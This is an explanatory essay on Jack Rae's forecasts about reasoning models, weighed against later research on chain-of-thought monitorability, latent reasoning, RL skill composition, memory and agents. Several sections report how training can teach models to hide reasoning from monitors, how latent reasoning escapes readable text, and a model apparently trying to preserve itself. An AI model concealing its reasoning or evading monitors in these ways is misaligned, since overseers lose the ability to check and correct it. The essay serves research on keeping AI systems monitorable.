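In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi recommends the strictest response, which is training only on the final output and never on whatever is used to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI has an "ongoing commitment" not to put optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that such a rule is easy to break by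 accident. It warns that these mistakes can make a model look better aligned than it is, and that later models may inherit the concealment if a developer trains them on the earlier models' thoughts.

A complete ban would also exclude training that makes thoughts more honest. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward thoughts for being informative about the model's own output. The measure they start from is mutual information,

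$$I(Z;A\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,Z),$$

which is how much reading the thoughts $Z$ reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer $A$ to question $Q$. Suppose that a model answers yes or no equally often, so that a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the thoughts let the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, and the thoughts have supplied 0.53. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose thoughts earlier training had made less useful for monitoring, and monitoring improved in all three. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It's an early result, but it does suggest that what matters is which property of the thoughts a developer rewards.

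Google DeepMind's safety team doesn't treat all such training as taboo either. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a framework for deciding when a developer can optimise the chain of thought without much risk to its readability. Their position is close to Rae's cautious "probably", but his answer didn't include this kind of analysis.

### When the text reflects the computation

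Even when training hasn't taught a model to conceal its reasoning, its written thoughts can be unfaithful, meaning that it may reach an answer one way and describe another. Shah and Farquhar recall that a couple of years earlier, most people they heard from considered the chain of thought unfaithful and therefore useless for monitoring. They disagreed because unfaithful thoughts tend to occur on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to get the answer.

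A model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, for the same reason Rae gave for why thinking works. If a harmful plan takes more steps than one pass through the model allows, some of the planning has to go through the chain of thought, where someone could read it. Shah and Farquhar call this the necessity argument and report experiments that support it.

The argument doesn't guarantee that a person could understand the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore use a language model to grade thoughts on legibility, which is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a human would need to reach the same output. The circular thoughts that Rae was willing to tolerate could have good coverage but poor legibility, while a neat template could easily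 be legible but omit reasoning that a human would need.

A model's written reasoning is useful even when it is imperfect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading it can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. Several Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which calls this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. A year later Shah and Farquhar described a tentative industry consensus that the chain of thought is "a very useful tool that is worth preserving". They are also preparing for its loss, after which they would rely more on AI control, safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against its developer.

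The most recent evidence is discouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the finding in its title as somewhat reassuring, since a model that can't control its chain of thought on request will probably struggle to hide things in it. By November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. They also found that models that predict text better can do more without any chain of thought. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent, though they called both measures imperfect.

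The second finding weakens the necessity argument, because a model that can do more in a single pass needs the text for fewer tasks. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the same link and asks all the leading labs to publish their figures. Cheng says that Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. On 2 December, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its own pre-release tests.

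### Reasoning without text

Labenz also asked about a December 2024 paper from Meta, which he called interesting but "kind of a scary paper". In an ordinary model, each pass through the network ends with a vector $h_t$, a long list of numbers. The model converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and uses that token's own vector as the input to the next pass. Meta's researchers used a method called latent reasoning, which skips the conversion and the choice and uses $h_t$ itself as the next input for several passes before the model writes anything.

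A rough calculation shows what the model gains by reasoning in vectors instead of tokens. Choosing one token out of 250,000 passes on at most $\log_2 250{,}000 \approx 18$ bits. A vector of 5,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, could in principle hold 80,000 bits. Networks use far less than that, but a vector can represent several possibilities at once, whereas choosing a token means settling on one. That would fit two results Labenz mentioned. The model reached similar performance in fewer passes, and there was some evidence that it explored options in parallel rather than one at a time. But people lose the written reasoning. Labenz said he would like to know what his AI is thinking as much as possible, and asked whether latent reasoning should be taboo.

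Rae was against banning a technology before anyone had studied and understood it, unless the arguments for a ban were "incredibly strong". If latent reasoning led to better thinking, and researchers could make it interpretable and safe, he saw no reason not to explore it. He cited MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system, as a precedent. MuZero planned in latent vectors, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero worked through the actual positions that could follow each move. Rae considered MuZero the most powerful of the series, and said researchers could still decode its vectors into game states.

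Labenz replied, on behalf of "the skeptic or the safety hawk", that a game has a definite state to decode, but that nothing comparable exists for what happens inside a general-purpose AI.

The analogy supports Rae on performance but supports him much less on interpretability. A Go board has 361 points, each black, white or empty, so a researcher can decode one of MuZero's vectors, play the same moves on a real board and count the mistakes. When a language model is deciding how to answer an email, nobody has a correct description of its reasoning to compare with the decoded one. MuZero also learned to predict what planning needs, such as good moves and the likely result, and its training didn't require its vectors to reproduce the board. Even a perfectly decoded position would show which position the system is considering but not why it prefers one move to another.

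Rae called the objection comparing vectors with written thoughts "a really good point", and said that researchers need tools for both to trace how closely the thoughts match the underlying computation. He was right, since written thoughts can also misrepresent that computation, but people can at least start by reading the text.

DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, is a closer test than MuZero. It generates text by refining it over repeated steps, and carries continuous values from one step to the next. According to arxiviq, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* describes a way to compress those values into readable tokens. This is the kind of decoding Rae hoped for, in a model that handles general language. It may be harder in a model whose vectors stay further from text.

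The same researchers measure opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest run of computation a model can do without passing through something readable. An ordinary network with 100 layers has a depth of about 100, because after that it has to write a token. If it reasons in vectors for 1,000 passes, the depth rises to about 100,000. The necessity argument then offers very little protection, unless someone can decode the intermediate vectors.

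Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers said Astra reasons less in visible text, and notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose regularly, with outside verification, how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and suggests measuring it by opaque serial depth. Such disclosure would avoid the taboo Rae objected to and let outsiders check whether a developer had met his condition that the vectors be interpretable.

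### Would interpretability keep up?

Rae's case for latent reasoning depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Labenz doubted that this progress would come in time. He had spent hours reading Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of March 2025, which builds a more readable "replacement model" and uses it to trace how a language model reaches its output. He admired the work, but noted that the replacement models could explain only 50% of behaviours and that the method added many error terms to make up the difference. He would also have labelled some of the internal features differently.

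Rae was more hopeful. He didn't expect capability to improve exponentially while interpretability and safety work improved linearly, because stronger models are also better tools for studying models. "I would imagine the two are going to track each other," he said.

Even if he was right, that might not be enough, because understanding can keep pace with capability without catching up. Suppose both double every year, but understanding starts at half the level of capability. The ratio between them stays the same, but the gap doubles every year. This is only an illustration, since neither quantity has a natural unit.

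Google DeepMind's interpretability work has had mixed results. Its team had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks designed to separate a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Shah and Farquhar say the team found "primarily negative results" when it applied them to practical tasks, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team has since helped Google use probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity, to counter misuse of its products. It also investigated why a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

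The mechanism Rae described exists. Shah and Farquhar's colleagues have AI agents compare versions of a model to find out what a change in training did, and use automated methods to look for the causes of misbehaviour. But Rae's forecast leaves out that better text prediction, which makes a model a more capable research assistant, also lets it do more without writing anything down. Researchers therefore need better tools just to see as much as they did before.

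## What did Rae expect next, and what has happened?

Rae made several forecasts in the first half of 2025. He hoped that interpretability would keep up with capability, and his other forecasts were mostly about what models would be able to do. He gave no dates or numbers, but several of the forecasts are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

### Can reinforcement learning teach new skills?

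On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked whether models learn new fundamental concepts during post-training, the stages after pretraining that include reinforcement learning. Rae replied, "My sense is they have to." He argued that if researchers are going to build AGI, and especially models that surpass people at critical tasks, reinforcement learning has to do more than reshape behaviour copied from human text, and he said he would "totally bet" on it.

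That argument is about what AGI would need, and it doesn't show that current training provides it. Later the same month, Yue and colleagues (2025) published evidence that it doesn't, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave pretrained models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training often improved the score on a single attempt but didn't widen the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it.

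It sounds odd that a model could be better on one attempt and worse on a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Take an invented test with two problems:

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 4% | 22% | 99% |
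| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has doubled the single-attempt score, but the model can no longer solve problem B. This can happen because the model learns only from its successes. With eight attempts per question, the base model would fail all eight on problem B about 72% of the time and learn nothing from them. Meanwhile, its successes on problem A reinforce what works there, and the model can stop using the rarer approach that B needs.

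Large values of $k$ can overstate the base model's ability, though, because a model that gives many different answers gets credit for problems it can't solve. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Liu and colleagues (2025) answered in May with *ProRL*, which argued that earlier studies had trained too briefly and on too narrow a set of tasks. Their longer training produced a model that solved some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, partly supported both sides. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while the single-attempt score kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* describes the early gains as reasoning patterns that had been "dormant" since pretraining, which a sceptic could fairly take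 as conceding that the base model already had them.

Experiments that control what a model knows beforehand are more informative. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes one by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models individual functions $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. For example, if $g$ doubles a word's first letter and $f$ reverses the word, "cat" should become "tacc". Reinforcement learning could then teach the models combinations they had never seen, and the habit of combining carried over to new settings.

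Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 to make 26 (3 × 7 + 5). Models trained by reinforcement learning solved puzzles with more numbers, and different arrangements of operations, than they had seen in training. They kept struggling with some arrangements, particularly those that nest most of the operations on the right-hand side of the expression.

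A model has to learn the component skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had learned the component skills gained a lot from reinforcement learning on composite tasks, while one fine-tuned directly on the composite tasks gained almost nothing. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed eight basic operations, a third of the total, and reinforcement learning alone didn't recover them. Restoring them in isolation didn't help much with longer chains either, because the model needed to practise them in combination.

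Facts seem to behave differently from skills. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models recalled facts before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did much better with up to 64 attempts, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The training had mostly made it easier for the models to recall knowledge they already had.

Shortly before saying "they have to", Rae made a more precise claim to Labenz, that good reinforcement learning would teach a model to "compose maybe some more primitive skills" into larger ones. This ability is important because much of mathematics and programming consists of new combinations of known steps. The experiments support his claim, but they give little support to the idea that a model can use reward alone to learn primitive skills it lacks.

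### Infinite context and unsolved memory

In the February episode of Google AI: Release Notes, Rae was optimistic about how much a model could take in at once. Analytics India Magazine paraphrased him as believing that "infinite context" would need engineering but no research breakthrough, though he may have put it more carefully. Nearly six weeks later, when Labenz asked whether memory was solved or needed a conceptual advance, Rae said, "I still don't think memory is solved." He expected "really cool breakthroughs" there.

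Rae had joined DeepMind in 2014 to work on episodic memory, and his doctorate was on "lifelong reasoning with sparse and compressive memories". He told Labenz that something along the lines of DeepMind's neural Turing machine and differentiable neural computer would probably prevail. Those systems combine a neural network with a separate memory, and the network learns what to write there and when to read it back.

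The two remarks are consistent if the first was about the context window and the second about memory. A transformer has to store vectors for every earlier token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and stores 2,000 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. Each token then takes up 400 kilobytes, so a million tokens take 400 gigabytes and a billion take 400 terabytes. Engineers can spread that over more chips, and the method itself sets no limit. But somebody who wants an assistant to remember decades of conversation will probably want it to discard most of the text, which raises the separate problem of deciding what to keep.

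Rae told Labenz that windows of 1 million or 10 million tokens were "starting to verge on lifelong scales", depending on how one represents the text or video. That is generous for plain text, because a million tokens is about 750,000 words, and a person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day gets through that many in 25 days.

He also said that 2.5 Pro seemed to have read everything in a long input and wasn't "missing out key details". But the model missed a good deal in the Gemini Team's retrieval tests at a million tokens, which suggests that it can't always find everything in a text, even when the text fits in its context window.

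Context windows haven't kept growing everywhere. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, accepts up to 262,000 tokens, according to *Life After Llama*. That is about a quarter of the length at which Google had tested 2.5 Pro a year earlier. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) advertised "Active Memory", which keeps important information about a user between conversations and retrieves it when relevant. Rae called this kind of problem unsolved in April. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement how the feature works, so it isn't yet evidence for the designs he prefers.

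### Tools and agents

Rae told Kilpatrick that a model would use "more and more tools during thinking", with Google Search and Maps as examples. To use a tool, the model writes a request partway through its thinking, such as a search query or a piece of code. Outside software runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues thinking from there. This lets a model do long multiplication by running a program instead of writing out the steps in prose.

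This forecast began to come true within months. By the World's Fair, Rae listed tool use among the strategies Gemini had learned to use while thinking.

Rae expected reasoning to bring agents reliability and "complex capability". The second depends heavily on the first. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). An agent that notices and repairs half its mistakes finishes about 61% of the time ($0.995^{100}$), and one that repairs nine in ten finishes about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100}$). Self-correction, which had so impressed Rae in the early experiments, therefore helps far more on a long task than on a single question.

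Google has since built agents into much of its business. Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* reports that one agent system, Antigravity, now connects Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and AI Studio. Antigravity is a harness, which is software that runs a model's tools and manages its work. Kilpatrick expects models to take over most of what harnesses do within about a year.

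That shows companies have adopted agents, but wide use doesn't show that the agents are reliable. The best models did noticeably worse on *Humanity's First Exam* when they had to be right every time, and an agent on a long task has to be almost that consistent.

Labenz wondered whether models would also absorb specialist systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, instead of calling them as tools. Rae thought it would depend on how much training on general data helps with specialist data, and vice versa. If a language model's general knowledge barely improves its predictions about proteins, developers might as well keep the specialist system separate. Google has taken a step towards merging models in Omni, which *Sequoia Capital* describes as a single model built to replace several separate ones.

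### Ramanujan's textbook

At the World's Fair, Rae presented Deep Think, which uses parallel chains of thought, as the next step in having models think for longer. A user submits a hard problem and comes back later for the answer. Rae showed an animation of Deep Think working on an Olympiad algebra problem, in which the model starts a proof by contradiction, follows two separate ideas and combines them into a correct proof. He said there was "not that much you can take away from this video."

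Running chains in parallel mainly saves time. Eight chains of 4,000 tokens use about as many tokens as one chain of 32,000 and can finish in an eighth of the time, but one chain can't use another's results until the system combines them.

He was also excited about open-ended programming. Colleagues had asked Gemini to reproduce DQN, DeepMind's early system for learning Atari games, from the original paper. In minutes, it wrote the algorithm, the training setup and even an emulator to run some of the games, the kind of work that used to take Rae and his colleagues months. That's impressive, but programmers had been publishing their own versions of DQN for years, and Gemini's pretraining data probably included many of them.

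Rae's larger ambition was a model that could start from a small body of knowledge and build on it over "millions or beyond" of thinking tokens. His example was the early twentieth-century mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who worked largely in isolation with what Rae called "this one math textbook". From it he produced "many textbooks' worth of thinking" and a great deal of new mathematics.

The book was G. S. Carr's *Synopsis*, which states thousands of results, mostly without proofs. It resembles the data used in outcome-based training, because it gave Ramanujan the answers but he had to work out the steps himself.

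AI has since solved much harder problems. Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025) mentions that Google's work earned a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But Olympiad problems already have solutions, and strong teenagers find them in a few hours.

In September 2026, OpenAI came closer to what Rae hoped for by solving the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about a century. At an assumed 50 tokens a second each, they would have written about 160 billion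 tokens.

Rae was therefore right that enough thinking could push past what people know, and "millions or beyond" turned out to be a modest estimate. The Navier–Stokes proof shows the value of spending compute on a model that has already learned from an enormous library, but it doesn't test his hope about data efficiency. Present-day models start with far more mathematics than any person could read, whereas Ramanujan started with very little. A proper test would severely restrict a model's training data and measure how far it got by thinking.

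It's also disputed how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

In the March conversation on Unsupervised Learning, the speakers distinguished between solving problems and finding them. According to TubeGraph, asking novel questions in fields like mathematics is the hardest part, and solving existing ones is the safer bet. That view has held up well so far, since the Navier–Stokes question was famous long before any language model existed.

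Twenty-five Fields medallists accept in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) that AI can now solve major problems, but they call this a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Ramanujan is an awkward example here because he left notebooks full of results without proofs, and other mathematicians spent decades working out why they were true.

### Gemini 3 writing Gemini 4

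One of the two guests on Unsupervised Learning named a more practical milestone, when a model like Gemini 3 could write Gemini 4. TubeGraph doesn't identify the speaker, so it may have been Shazeer rather than Rae. At the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro was eight days from release, and AI was helping Google's engineers with pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), bug fixes and code reviews.

Google released Gemini 4 in the autumn of 2026, but whether Gemini 3 wrote it depends on what "write" means. An AI could produce nearly all the code for a new model while people decided what to try. The milestone is more interesting if the AI makes those decisions, because only then would each generation speed up the research behind the next.

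Research on that stronger version gives mixed results. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) had AI agents post-train other models. On a test of school mathematics, the agents used about 3.7 million tokens for each extra point. On AIME 2025, they used about 14 million more tokens to get one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents put the extra effort into refining their original strategy when they needed a different one.

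Reinforcement learning might teach models better judgement, but calculating the reward takes a lot of compute. A computer can check a sum in a moment, but the only sure way to check an idea for improving a model is to train the model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instead has another model predict how much each proposal would help, and uses the prediction as the reward. It runs some of the experiments from time to time to keep the predictions accurate. The approach is promising, but it relies on a learned judge that the model being trained could exploit, which DeepSeek had avoided for R1-Zero.

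### AGI and its risks

Rae told Labenz in April 2025 that "the current systems to me feel like AGI." He gave the example that 2.5 Pro could write a complex code base in one go, which his team would have considered futuristic three years before. But he said the systems still needed a much better memory, deeper and more reliable reasoning, and the ability to act with many tools in open-ended settings. He thought that together these would "really feel like AGI" to a lot of people. He found it hard to say when that would happen, but thought it was "coming quite fast".

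Rae was describing an impression, so his forecast is hard to prove wrong. His list is more useful because it implies that thinking alone wouldn't be enough. TubeGraph reports the same view from the March conversation, in which the missing ingredient was the ability to act in complex environments.

Rae, who had spent most of his career on pretraining, gave Labenz a similar reason for not relying on it alone. He said that a model that predicted text as well as possible would best understand whatever produced that text, but that people also want a model to follow instructions and do things nobody has done before.

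In 2026 his former colleague Kilpatrick still spoke of AGI as yet to come. Sequoia Capital reports his view that superintelligence will arrive much earlier in particular fields, such as mathematics, finance and science.

Rae has said very little in public about the dangers of AGI. In a conversation of more than an hour on Unsupervised Learning, the chapter on the subject lasts less than two and a half minutes. According to TubeGraph's summary, the concerns included how to make sure that an AI more intelligent than its creators behaves predictably, and how AGI would affect jobs and the economy. The speakers also mentioned groups inside Google that work on safety and unintended consequences, and said that people might need new sources of meaning if their labour mattered less. Here too, Shazeer may have made some or all of the remarks.

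### After the move to Meta

During his World's Fair talk, Rae mentioned an update to 2.5 Pro that had come out that day, 5 June. Six days later, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Taps Top Researchers From Google, Sesame for New AI Lab* (2025) reported that he was expected to join Meta's new "superintelligence" team. By late August, Business Insider had found at least ten more researchers who had gone from DeepMind to Meta since July.

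The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) doesn't name Rae, so there is no basis for crediting him with any particular part of the model. But it addresses several of the problems he had talked about while at Google.

One was overthinking. Meta trained Muse Spark to be correct subject to a penalty on thinking time. A simple version of such a reward is

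$$R(q,a) - \beta\,|z|,$$

where $|z|$ is the number of thinking tokens and $\beta$ is the price of each. If $\beta$ is 0.00002, then cutting the thoughts from 10,000 tokens to 5,000 is worth 0.1, as much as a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy. On tests such as AIME, Meta saw the model improve at first by thinking for longer. Then the penalty took hold, and the model learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens. After that its solutions grew again, and its results improved further.

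This puts direct pressure on the thoughts, though only on their length. It doesn't particularly encourage the model to hide cheating, but shorter thoughts may leave out steps that a human reader would need.

Muse Spark also has a Contemplating mode, in which several agents reason in parallel, and Meta compares it with Deep Think. Contemplating mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam. Meta says several agents got better results than one agent thinking for longer, with a similar wait for the user.

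Meta reports that reinforcement learning steadily raised both the single-attempt score and pass@16 on the training problems, and concludes that the model became more reliable without losing diversity. But sixteen attempts are too few to settle the argument with Yue and colleagues about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has only a 15% chance of solving it in sixteen.

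Meta compared Muse Spark's successor, Muse Wonder Full, with a later version of Muse Spark, on tasks like those it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it hadn't. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the familiar ones would have predicted. Meta says this is because the gains from post-training carry over more widely when the pretrained model is larger and stronger. The two models probably differ in other ways too, but the explanation agrees with the experiments on composition, in which reinforcement learning achieved the most when the model already had good parts to combine.
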